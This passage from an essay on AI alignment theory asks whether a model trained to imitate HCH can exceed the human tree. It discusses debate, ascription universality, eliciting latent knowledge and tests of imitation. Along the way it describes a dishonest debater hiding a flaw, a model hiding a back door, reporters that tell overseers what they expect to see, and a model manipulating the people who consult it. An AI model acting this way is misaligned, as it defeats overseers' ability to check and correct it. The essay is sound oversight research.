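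Each grandmaster solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

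The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because four people is a very small sample and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped rule this out, but the team ran that comparison only when the student was a program.

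In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk about the study, team member Kim (2023) mentions that there were some concepts no grandmaster learned. But each grandmaster had a different set, so only one person had tried to learn each of those concepts. We also can't tell from the study how many of the concepts removed by the first filter were useful but too hard to learn.

So people can learn at least some concepts that no human had before. Whether people in the tree could do the same depends on who they are and how long they have. Kim says coaches may spend weeks, months or even years teaching players at this level one new thing. A person in the tree has a day at most. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners can take in only what is a little beyond their present ability. A concept that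 a world champion can learn from a few puzzles may be too hard for a good club player. Which concepts count as ones "humans can understand" therefore depends on who is chosen as Hugh.

The grandmasters also had AlphaZero to learn from, but the people in HCH have no such teacher. They can learn a concept only if one of them discovers it or finds it written down. A model could therefore exceed the tree by using an idea that Hugh would understand if someone showed it to him, but that nobody in the tree would have thought of.

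One of the puzzles shows how this could happen. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 first, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to e3. The pawn move exposes Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Players usually value a queen at nine points and the other two pieces at six together, so by that count the trade is bad.

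Suppose the ten-level tree tries to find this move by search, with each person asking about the ten most promising moves. The trade is complete after eleven turns, counting both players'. People on the bottom level see the position after nine, when White is about to lose the queen. They can easily foresee the last two turns, but then they have to judge whether White is better off, and everything they have learned about the value of the pieces suggests that White is not. A much deeper tree could play every line to the end of the game and find the right move without anyone having AlphaZero's idea.

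### Results that nobody in the tree understands

Christiano wants the tree to answer questions that no single person in it could take in. *Universality and security amplification* even proposes a measure of how much smaller each piece should be. Let $\mu(Q)$ be the probability that a question comes up when a person picks questions at random, sometimes by choosing a larger question and taking one of the smaller questions it leads to. The complexity of the question is then

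$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q).$$

A smaller question is less complex if it could have come from many different larger ones. For instance, someone might ask when an event happened to find out whether it helped cause the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each person asks 16 questions, someone who reads one of them should have at most a one-in-32 chance of guessing which larger question it came from. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition, but it shows what he was aiming for. In a tree built this way, most people don't know which larger question they are helping to answer.

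He also suggests that a very large table of human answers to simple questions might be enough to produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour, if the tree consulted it often enough. Anyone could check an entry in the table, but checking entries wouldn't reveal what the whole tree was doing. Christiano thought that if amplification worked well, there was about an even chance that researchers would understand the set of simple questions behind it, and that otherwise the set would be something messy learned from people.

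*Towards formalizing universality* describes a method that could give good answers for reasons nobody can see. To forecast whether the stock market will rise today, the method fills in a square table of numbers, $A$, where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ represents the probability that propositions $i$ and $j$ are both true. Among the tables consistent with the known facts, it picks the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from all the entries, and reads the forecast from that table.

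A small version is easy to work out by hand. Suppose Hugh knows only that the market always rises when the central bank cuts interest rates. Let $p$ be the probability of a rise and $q$ the probability of a cut, and let the first row stand for something certainly true. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & p & q \\ p & p & q \\ q & q & q \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det A = (1-p)\,q\,(p-q).$$

The determinant is largest when $p = 2/3$ and $q = 1/3$, so the method forecasts a two-thirds chance of a rise. Here the forecast is easy to explain, because the market rises in two of the three possibilities (a cut and a rise, a rise without a cut, and neither).

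With thousands of propositions, nobody could see from the table why the forecast is reasonable, but a tree could still do the arithmetic, with each person handling a few numbers. Christiano can give a kind of argument for why this method should work, but he points out that finding the argument may be much harder than finding the method. He also doesn't expect every good way of reasoning to have an argument people can follow.

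HCH could therefore give an answer that depends on a pattern no node understands, which contradicts the argument's first conclusion. Hubinger's ban on running arbitrary programs would rule out some cases like this. But a ban on everything people can't follow would also exclude methods they have good reason to trust. If the forecasts had been right for years, Hugh might sensibly rely on them, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The argument holds only for a tree whose instructions forbid relying on such methods, and that tree would be less capable.

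### Concepts in the answer and concepts inside the model

The last step of the argument has a different weakness, because an answer can "depend on" a concept in two ways. A reader may need the concept to understand the answer, or the model may have used it to work out what HCH would say. Hubinger says that a model that aims to match HCH doesn't have to resemble HCH internally at all. It would use whatever powerful search and prediction methods it had to find the answer closest to HCH's.

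Suppose a model is imitating the grandmaster in the bishop puzzle. The faithful answer is e3, because that is where the grandmaster put the bishop. The model might evaluate the position as well as AlphaZero does, find that g5 is better, and predict that the grandmaster will miss it because it looks unnatural. The imitation would be perfect, even though the model used a concept the grandmaster lacked.

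*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* discusses a similar case with ordinary trees. People have some procedure for deciding whether an object is a tree, and a good enough fake can fool them. A model that predicts people needs to learn this procedure, because it determines what they will say. The model may also describe what is really there more accurately in its own concepts. According to the essay, these will probably move further from human concepts as models become more capable. If Hugh would mistake a papier-mâché tree for a real one, a faithful imitation of Hugh has to call it a tree too.

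A commenter hoped that a model learning from human feedback in a real environment would have to connect human concepts to the things they refer to. The essay's author replied that papier-mâché would still fool the person giving the feedback. HCH should do better than one person, since a copy of Hugh can ask what the bark is like under a microscope. But if no copy thinks to ask, a faithful imitation must repeat the mistake.

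If the people in the tree use only methods they can follow, a perfect imitation won't give an answer that can't be understood without a concept none of them could learn. An answer like that is evidence that the model has exceeded the tree. Finding such concepts inside the model is not enough, because tools that read its internal activity would also have to show what it uses them for.

The evidence is hard to collect, because someone who fails to understand an answer can't tell whether any of a billion other people would have understood it within a day. An answer that everybody understands, such as a newly measured boiling point, may still exceed the tree.

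### Whether concepts turn alien as models improve

Chris Olah, who studies what neural networks learn, has a hypothesis about when alien concepts should appear. Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, written when Olah led a team at OpenAI, and warned that the post was his own interpretation.

On this account, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. For example, Olah found that the image-recognition network InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until models reached roughly human level. After that, their concepts would still be clear, but more and more of them would be concepts that people don't have.

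A model that could imitate a billion people working together would presumably be well past human level. If Olah is right, we should expect it to contain alien concepts even if its imitation is perfect.

Hubinger suggested that models might seem to become harder to understand only because the overseer is an unaided human. An overseer with a model's help might keep up, or at least level off at a high degree of understanding. This is plausible for concepts like AlphaZero's, which people can learn from well-chosen examples. It is less convincing for a table with thousands of rows, which may have no explanation. Even if the overseer learns a concept from the model, that doesn't show that the tree would have had it. That depends on whether the tree can know what the model knows.

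The evidence from chess fits parts of the hypothesis. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the network's activity, although AlphaZero had not trained on human games. So even a program well beyond human level can share many concepts with people. Schut and colleagues compared how varied the network's activity was when it processed AlphaZero's games and human games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns of activity and human games produced 7,857. The difference is about 5%, but the number of patterns is only a rough measure of the number of concepts, and we can't tell from it which concepts help win games.

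Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones, where random guessing would get 50% on a yes-or-no concept. This looks like a shift from human concepts to alien ones as the model gets closer to choosing a move, but the deeper layers might keep the human concepts in a form that the tests couldn't read. The drop also occurs within a single model, while Olah's hypothesis compares models of different ability.

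Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen. They consider the opposite view, that the gap has been closing as models improve and will eventually disappear. They reply that it could narrow while machines were catching up with people, but will probably widen again once machines do things nobody knows how to do.

### Words that models understand and people don't

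They propose inventing words for machine concepts, as chess players did for forks and pins. They accept that a long enough description in ordinary language might work instead, but think it would be too cumbersome to use. Length matters even more in HCH, because whoever needs the concept has only one short session to learn it.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can explain such a word. They added a made-up word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small Google language model, and trained it on examples in which requests containing the word were followed by a particular kind of answer, such as flattery or a deliberately wrong answer. Training changed only the numbers that represent the new word. They then asked Gemma what the word meant, and tested its description by putting it into the request in place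 of the word.

Across seven concepts, the new words moved Gemma's answers an average of 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the examples. Gemma's own long descriptions of the words moved them 83% of the way, and its best single-word synonyms moved them 39%. The descriptions were also unreliable. For a word that made Gemma use "like" very often, the description was less than a third as effective as the word itself. All seven concepts were already human ones, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could explain an idea no human has.

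Some of the synonyms were strange. For a made-up word that meant "answer in a single sentence", one of Gemma's suggestions was "lack". When the team asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to four on Gemini, a larger Google model that had never seen the made-up word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

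Models can have the same trouble with people's new words. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites an experiment in which replacing one word with a newly coined near-synonym almost halved the quality of machine translation. If copies of Hugh invented terms for what they discovered, a model imitating them might misread the terms.

"Lack" is the more worrying case for the comprehensibility argument, because an answer in plain English may still rely on a meaning that no human reader would see. In HCH, a message can only mean what Hugh takes it to mean. But trainers may let the model answer some questions in Hugh's place, and then models write messages for other models to read. A word like "lack" could then change the answers that the next model learns to imitate, and a person reading the messages would probably take it for a mistake.

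## How a model comes to exceed the tree, and what follows

Suppose a hospital asks a model trained to imitate HCH which of two drugs to stock. The people in the tree, after reading the trials, would choose the older drug. The model recommends the newer one, and over the next year patients do better on it. Even so, the hospital has lost its reason for trusting the model. The case for safety was that the people in the tree would have given the same answer, by steps they endorsed, and here they would not have. The model may have found a real pattern in how patients respond, or it may have been optimising for something else that happened to favour the newer drug, and a year of good results is consistent with both.

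The point of training is speed, so a model that is only faster than the tree is no cause for concern. If it takes one second to give the answer that the ten-level tree would reach in ten days, the argument for trusting the tree also applies to that answer. The model becomes a concern when it knows something that nobody in the tree would have found out, or reasons in a way that they couldn't or wouldn't.

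### How training takes a model past the tree

A model compresses the tree if it gives the tree's answers with far less computation than the tree would need. Suppose Hugh wants the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to $N$. In a ten-level tree, he splits the list into ten parts, his copies split their parts again, and the copies on the bottom level add up ten numbers each. The tree can handle lists of up to ten billion numbers. A model can't store all those sums, but it may find that $N(N+1)/2$ produces every one of them. The formula also works for lists that are too long for the tree. Hugh would probably use this formula himself, since many people know it. But if the model found a pattern that nobody had noticed, it would exceed the tree just by learning to imitate the tree with less computation.

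In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger suggests that a person helped by the current model should inspect the next one whenever the target of training changes. This overseer is at least as strong as the system that the new model is copying. But a new model that compresses what the target does may become stronger than the target, and possibly stronger than the overseer. Hubinger says that training can't be competitive without such compression, meaning that a team with a reasonable lead would lose that lead by avoiding compression.

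Knowledge from earlier training is harder to notice. Christiano's loop is easiest to understand with a starting model that knows nothing, but developers would almost certainly start with a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. Suppose this model gives a new chemical's boiling point as 87°C, a figure from a laboratory report that nobody in the tree can access. Hugh consults the model, believes it and repeats the figure. The next model learns to answer 87°C, and Hugh repeats that too. The model's answer now matches Hugh's, so $M(Q) = H(Q, M)$ holds and minimizing the imitation loss doesn't change the answer. If the original model had given 92°C, that figure would have persisted in the same way.

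Developers may also add a reward for good results or high ratings. Suppose the tree would always give answer A, but a test rewards answer B. If the model gives B with probability $p$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the reward, the total loss is

$$-\ln(1-p) - \lambda p.$$

When $\lambda$ is 1 or less, the loss is smallest if the model never gives B. Above that, the loss is smallest at $p = 1 - 1/\lambda$, so the model gives B half the time when $\lambda = 2$ and nine times in ten when $\lambda = 10$. This may be what the developers want if B really is better. But the reward tracks only what the test measures, so training now rewards doing well on the test even in ways no person would have chosen. Two of the eleven proposals Hubinger compares add reinforcement learning to amplification.

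Finally, the people in the tree may carry out a search that none of them understands, as they could in Hubinger's proofs with Turing machines. A model that copies their answer hasn't exceeded the tree, but the answer no longer comes from human judgment. If the instructions forbid such searches and the model runs one anyway, it has exceeded the tree. A search can also happen without anyone starting it. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano expects that in a large enough group of people, ideas will compete to be passed on, and that the survivors may form systems with something like beliefs of their own.

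### A proof that nobody has understood yet

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had vetted the formal statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked the proof.

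Understanding of the proof lags far behind the checking of it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) provides a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements without proving any of them outright. Rubinstein also checked the Lean code and found no errors in its 175,187 files.

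Nobody trained Claude to imitate HCH, so the proof isn't a failed imitation. If a model meant to imitate the ten-level tree had produced it, the computer's check would show that the proof was correct, but not whether the tree would have found it.

The tree has enough labour to write 17 million lines of Lean. If each copy of Hugh wrote ten lines in a day, the job would take 1.7 million copies, or about 0.15% of the tree. Mathematicians' long failure to find a proof isn't strong evidence that the tree would fail. Even if a thousand of them had worked on nothing else since 1859, they would have put in about 167,000 years, while the tree has three million. But Torres cites a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and somebody in the tree would have to see how to combine all that after a single day's work. A tree of unlimited depth could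 find the proof by checking every possible text in order of length, but ten levels are nowhere near enough, and careful instructions forbid that sort of search.

The tree's answer to "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" also depends on the date. In October 2026, the tree would have said it was probably true but unproved, unless it had found a proof itself. Now Hugh can read the certificate and say yes. A model that claimed to have a proof in October may have exceeded the tree, but a model that claims to have one today may only be repeating what anyone can look up.

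Mathematicians can accept this proof without knowing where it came from, because Lean checks everything that matters about it. The hospital can't accept its drug recommendation that way, because a recommendation can be right about survival but still be wrong about something nobody thought to measure.

### A tree that knows what its imitator knows

Christiano hopes to make oversight work by ensuring that the tree has all the knowledge the model has. The model could then still be faster than the tree, but not better informed.

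Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the problem using an overseer B who gives an agent A a reward $B(y)$ for each output $y$, but cares about the output's true value, $U(y)$. Rewarding the agent works if $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to the agent, which means roughly that the agent can't predict which way B's estimate is wrong. B can fail this condition even if it is smarter than the agent. For example, if the agent writes a story by copying most of it from an obscure book, a brilliant overseer who hasn't read that book will reward the agent for originality, even though the agent has the information to see that this is a mistake.

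Ascription universality is Christiano's attempt to say what the overseer would need. The definition compares HCH's beliefs with those of an arbitrary computation $C$. To find HCH's beliefs, we ask it questions and take its answers at face value. We can't do this with $C$, which may not answer questions at all, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, suppose $C$ outputs 1 when given 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime. Then we can say that $C$ believes the number is prime.

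Write $\mathbb{E}^1[X]$ for HCH's estimate of a quantity $X$, $\mathbb{E}^2[X]$ for the estimate we ascribe to $C$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the expectations of an observer who is deciding whom to trust. HCH's beliefs dominate $C$'s, from this observer's point of view, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\right]$$

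for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever the observer learns about what HCH and $C$ believe, their best guess at $X$ is what they expect HCH to say.

No fixed system can dominate every computation, because some computation will always be more sophisticated than it is. Christiano therefore writes $A[C]$ for a question-answering system whose resources depend on the complexity of $C$ and which may also be able to inspect $C$. $A$ is ascription universal if $A[C]$ dominates $C$ for every $C$. He wants $A[C]$ to need only slightly more power than $C$.

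One of his examples uses the rule that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. Suppose there are records of 20 of Bob's poker hands. He twitched in eight of the ten hands where he bluffed and in two of the ten where he had good cards. $C$ searches for a rule that fits the records and settles on the rule that Bob twitches 80% of the time when bluffing and 20% of the time otherwise. Now Bob twitches again. If he bluffs half the time, $C$ in effect assigns a probability of 0.8 to his bluffing.

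HCH can examine the same records. Suppose it begins by giving this rule a 10% chance of being true, and otherwise assumes that Bob twitches half the time whatever he holds. The rule makes the records

$$\frac{0.8^{16} \times 0.2^{4}}{0.5^{20}} \approx 47$$

times as probable as the alternative does. By Bayes' theorem, HCH's confidence in the rule should rise to about 84%. Its estimate that Bob is bluffing is then $0.84 \times 0.8 + 0.16 \times 0.5$, or about 0.75. An observer who hears both estimates should go with 0.75, because HCH has considered everything that makes $C$'s estimate worth listening to, as well as the chance that the rule is wrong. If nobody in the tree had thought about Bob's eyes, HCH would have answered 0.5. An observer who knew how well $C$'s rule fitted the records would then have moved towards 0.8, and HCH would not have dominated $C$.

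This case is easy because people can understand the rule. Christiano also considers a computation $C$ that predicts what will happen in a room by simulating every atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, $C$ in some sense has extensive beliefs about them, but all of its numbers describe atoms. HCH would have to search for a hypothesis that connects the atoms to the people. Christiano hopes this wouldn't be much harder than finding the simulation.

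Universality would solve the oversight problem as follows. Let HCH reward each action $a$ with $\mathbb{E}^1[U(a)]$, its estimate of the action's true value, and suppose the model chooses $a$ over $b$ because $a$ earns more. Take $X = U(a) - U(b)$, and let $\Phi$ include the fact that HCH rates $a$ above $b$, along with whatever the observer has learned about the model's beliefs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a) - U(b) \mid \Phi] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbb{E}^1[U(a) - U(b)] \mid \Phi\right] > 0.$$

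So the observer also expects $a$ to be better, even after hearing what the model believes. In Christiano's example, a model proposes a computer design with a back door for an attacker. If the back door would work, a universal overseer knows about it and can give the design a low rating.

### Problems with the definition

Christiano uses the awkward name partly to signal that the definition is preliminary. One weakness of the definition is that it depends on the observer. Christiano says a debate he judged himself might be universal from his point of view, but one judged by Alice couldn't be unless he believed she knew everything he knew.

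A commenter pointed out an extreme case in which the equation fails for a reason unrelated to safety. If the observer has thought of a random number and told nobody, HCH can't know it. The commenter proposed a weaker condition, that once the observer has heard HCH's estimate of $X$, learning anything else about the two sets of beliefs should not change the observer's own estimate. Christiano showed that this condition can also fail when HCH is no worse informed than $C$. Suppose only the observer has seen how a coin landed, and $X$ is the weight of one ship if it came up heads and of another if it came up tails. HCH knows both weights but can only give an estimate somewhere between them, so the observer can do better by learning HCH's separate estimates for the two ships.

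The dependence on the observer is also a problem for a tree with small messages. Its people can't use much of what they know, so it can't be universal from the point of view of someone who can use that knowledge. Christiano considered judging such a tree from a similarly limited point of view. He thought we should be fairly happy to learn that someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to do good, since most disasters wouldn't depend on chemistry. But he thought a better definition wouldn't need arguments like this.

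Christiano doesn't define a "reasonable" way of ascribing beliefs either. Hubinger's *nuances with ascription universality* describes a gap here. Suppose a system that is trying to deceive its programmers were replaced with a table listing its output for every input. The table does no thinking, so there may be no hidden beliefs to find in it, but using it would have the same consequences. Something similar could happen if a capable system trained a simpler one. Hubinger concludes that the overseer has to understand the training process as well as the finished model. Christiano agreed that the training process was the hard thing to dominate.

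None of this shows that HCH is universal. Christiano expected that ordinary people reading whatever they liked would behave badly on some inputs. He also expected practical versions to need further ideas, including tools that let the people in the tree see what $C$ is computing. He worried most about computations that work well for reasons nobody can explain.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

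People in a tree can check a claim only by breaking it into steps that somebody can judge. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports experiments that cast doubt on whether this is enough. The experiments tested debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. The two sides break up their arguments as HCH would, but follow only one branch. If one side makes a false claim, the other should lead the judge to the step where the claim fails.

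Barnes and Christiano used people as the debaters and gave them physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is to blame. Their recipe is easiest to see in logic. To argue for a false statement $F$, the debater picks some unrelated statement $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

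- $A$ is true.
- If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. It is the first if $A$ is false and the second if $A$ is true, since $F$ is false. The debater can defend each claim with two more of the same kind, using new statements that are also as likely to be true as not. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and one of them is false. A judge who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

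An honest argument can be just as long. The judge checks 100 steps and finds them all correct, but the other debater insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. In both cases, one debater is confident, the other is doubtful, and nearly every step looks fine. Barnes and Christiano couldn't find a reliable way to tell the two cases apart without checking a large part of the argument.

Amplification has an equivalent problem. A person may split a question into smaller ones that the model doesn't know how to answer. The model's answers look reasonable, and the person combines them correctly into a wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano say trainers can't always tell this from a good split without unpacking the whole tree, which training a model was supposed to make unnecessary.

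This is a serious difficulty for universality as well. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident in a claim even when they couldn't write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from seeing thousands of similar cases. If a model has learned in the same way, the tree may have to replace the model's quick judgment with an enormous argument, and even the model might not be able to find the mistake in that argument.

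### Eliciting what a model knows

Another approach is to train the model to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this with an imaginary vault, where an AI system protects a diamond by operating complicated machinery. Part of the system predicts what the camera will show after each sequence of actions, and the owner picks a sequence whose video looks good. Some sequences let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or interfere with the camera. The predictor must in some sense know this, because it correctly predicts a video that shows a diamond when there isn't one.

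So the owner trains a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening in the vault. People can supply the correct answers only for simple situations, and at least two kinds of reporter would give all of those answers. A direct translator puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would say. When a thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who label the training examples ever make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

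Imitating HCH means deliberately building a human simulator. If nobody in HCH would spot the fake, a faithful imitation has to report that the diamond is safe, just as it had to classify papier-mâché as a real tree. To get the true answer, the owner needs a model that exceeds HCH and reports the truth.

Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that amplification and debate produce honest assistants that speed up science as much as possible. They still expect that people will be unable to keep up with the predictor in some cases, because training may acquire knowledge with less computation than science needs, even with such help. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If the assistants have only about as much computation as the predictor, the predictor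 may have learned things that the assistants never discover.

Changing the reward doesn't obviously help either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, to discourage reporters that ignore the information in it. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video, then answer according to that story. Its answers would vary as much as the trainers wanted without revealing whether the diamond was there.

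### A debate in which the judge doesn't need the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the critic no longer has to find the mistake. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one of these claims and labels its probability too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge. The prover earns points for correctly predicting how the estimator's probabilities will turn out to be wrong.

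In the logic example, the estimator can report that exactly one of the two claims is false, with a 50% chance for each. It follows that the argument fails. To earn points, the prover would have to identify which probability is too low, but it can't locate the flaw either, so it gains no points by hiding the flaw from everyone.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average winnings low with only moderately more computation. To be sure of winning, an honest prover must be able to answer every smaller question that comes up, and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable with parameter $\rho$ if, when each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. An earlier version defined stability in a way that caused an error in a main theorem,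 which the July 2026 version corrects.

Suppose two-thirds of the published studies support a drug. Even if a sixth of all the studies turned out to be worthless, at least half would still support it, and $\rho$ is only 4 however many studies there are. An argument that needs every one of $q$ claims has $\rho = q$. Training needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful signal from an argument $d$ levels deep. With two necessary claims at each of ten levels, that is $2^{10}$, or 1,024 debates, about as many as it would take to find the flaw by searching at random.

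The protocol therefore works best for conclusions that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence. It is safe for other arguments, in the sense that dishonest provers still don't benefit, but it will reject some true conclusions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematics separately, by requiring proofs in Lean. For example, a single false step could ruin a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That would make a debate hopeless, but a computer can check every line.

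The theorem's bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 64 if the prover splits each claim in two but about a billion if it splits each claim into ten. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that requires the true answers, so developers can't use it to build one. They would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator that good. The theorem also assumes that the honest prover knows the answers to questions that people can understand. A model whose knowledge can't be broken down into such questions doesn't satisfy this condition, and the theorem doesn't help the tree catch up with it.

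### What a developer can do about the gap

The cautious choice is to keep the model from exceeding the tree. The developer trains only by imitation and treats any answer the tree wouldn't have given as a fault, even if it is better. The hospital would then get the older drug. This keeps the original argument for safety but gives up everything the model could have added, and a competitor who offers the newer drug will look more helpful. Leaving out rewards for results isn't enough to enforce this limit, because a model can also exceed the tree by compressing it or by using knowledge from earlier training.

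The developer could make the tree more capable by adding levels or by giving people longer sessions, better sources or tools for examining the model. They could also change the question, since the tree might be able to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if it could never have found it. At 50 pages per person per day, 5,000 copies of Hugh could read all 250,000 pages in a day, or one copy could run Lean. The tree could then answer "Does this proof work?" itself. This works well where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. It is much less reliable for a long argument about policy or medicine, where one bad step could be hidden among thousands and no computer can look for it.

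The third option is to choose a stronger target, such as the one Hubinger suggested, which is to search for the hypothesis with the highest product of HCH's prior and fit to the data. In the full method, called imitative generalization, people then use that hypothesis to answer new questions, and a model learns to imitate them. Suppose every husky in 1,000 training photographs is standing on snow. "A husky is a dog on snow" and "a husky is a large, wolf-like dog" fit the photographs equally well, and ordinary training might learn either. HCH would consider the second far more plausible, so the search would choose it, and people using it would recognise a husky on grass. In harder subjects, the search would supply the theory, and people would still decide what follows from it.

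Christiano's work on universality includes a similar target, in which HCH does two jobs. It scores possible pieces of advice $a$ for a question $Q$, and it answers the question using the piece with the highest score:

$$A[C](Q) = \text{Answer}(Q, a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a \text{Info}(a, Q).$$

The advice can be about as long as the description of $C$. This gives HCH a way to use discoveries it didn't make, but it also means searching for whatever HCH rates most highly. If HCH badly overrates one hypothesis in a billion, a search through a trillion will come across about a thousand overrated hypotheses. The data will eliminate many, but not those that go wrong only in situations the data don't cover.

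Christiano and colleagues raise a different problem. The hypothesis that predicts best may not mention any of the things people care about. In the vault, it might describe only particles, with nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief. People could use it to predict very accurately what the camera will show but still be unable to tell whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues think that people who studied such a hypothesis for long enough might find the right way to interpret it, and that this interpretation might then seem obviously correct. They wanted to describe how people would recognise the right interpretation of any hypothesis, but had not managed to.

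## Testing the imitation by its answers

Before choosing between these options, a developer needs to know whether the model has exceeded the tree. Often the only evidence is the model's answers. For example, a hospital that rents a commercial model can ask it any number of questions but can't look inside it.

Three tests can judge the imitation from its answers alone. One compares the model with a person who consults it, one looks for the kinds of mistakes people make in the model's answers, and one asks the model to break an answer into steps that people can check. All three are reconstructed from the definition of HCH, although the statistic for comparing mistakes and the experiments on written reasoning come from published work. The worked examples use invented numbers.

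### Comparing the model with a person who consults it

If M has become a fixed point, it answers each question as a person consulting it would. To test this, the developer can record M's answers to a few hundred questions and give the same questions to people who may consult M but haven't seen those answers. Someone who doesn't know which answer is M's then judges whether M and the person agree.

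Two careful people with the same assistant will sometimes disagree, so the developer also needs a second helped person to answer each question. Suppose the two helped people agree on 85 questions out of 100. M passes if it agrees with each of them on about 84, and fails if it agrees on only 60. Both must be real people, because replacing them with M, as trainers sometimes do, would mean comparing M with itself.

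Suppose M recommends the newer of the hospital's two drugs. A doctor who consults M asks what each trial measured, how long it lasted and what side effects it found, then settles on the older drug. M has failed the test on this question, but a model that had learned imperfectly would fail too, so the failure doesn't show that M exceeded the tree. The developer has to look at why the answers differ. M fell short of the tree if the doctor found a side effect that M's answer didn't account for, and probably exceeded it if M was right because of something the doctor couldn't learn by asking it smaller questions.

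M can also pass the test after exceeding the tree. In the boiling-point example, the person believes M's figure and repeats it. Forbidding people to forward the original question to M helps only if M's replies to smaller questions don't reveal the figure. If M has found the formula for adding up whole numbers, it passes even on lists too long for the tree, because a person who adds M's totals for the parts gets the same result. The test doesn't distinguish a good fixed point from a bad one when questions loop. Disagreements too rare to notice in the test can also compound over many levels.

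M might even produce agreement by changing what the person does. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* points out that a model that chooses its replies for their consequences might give simpler, and so less useful, replies so that the person consulting it is easier to predict. M and the person would then agree more often because M's replies gave the person less help. To rule this out, the developer has to find out what people do without M.

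### Looking for people's mistakes

Real people can form a tree of two or three levels and answer questions whose answers the developer already knows. A faithful imitation should make the same mistakes as the tree. If the tree gets 80 of 200 questions wrong and M gets 60 of those 80 right, M is not copying the tree.

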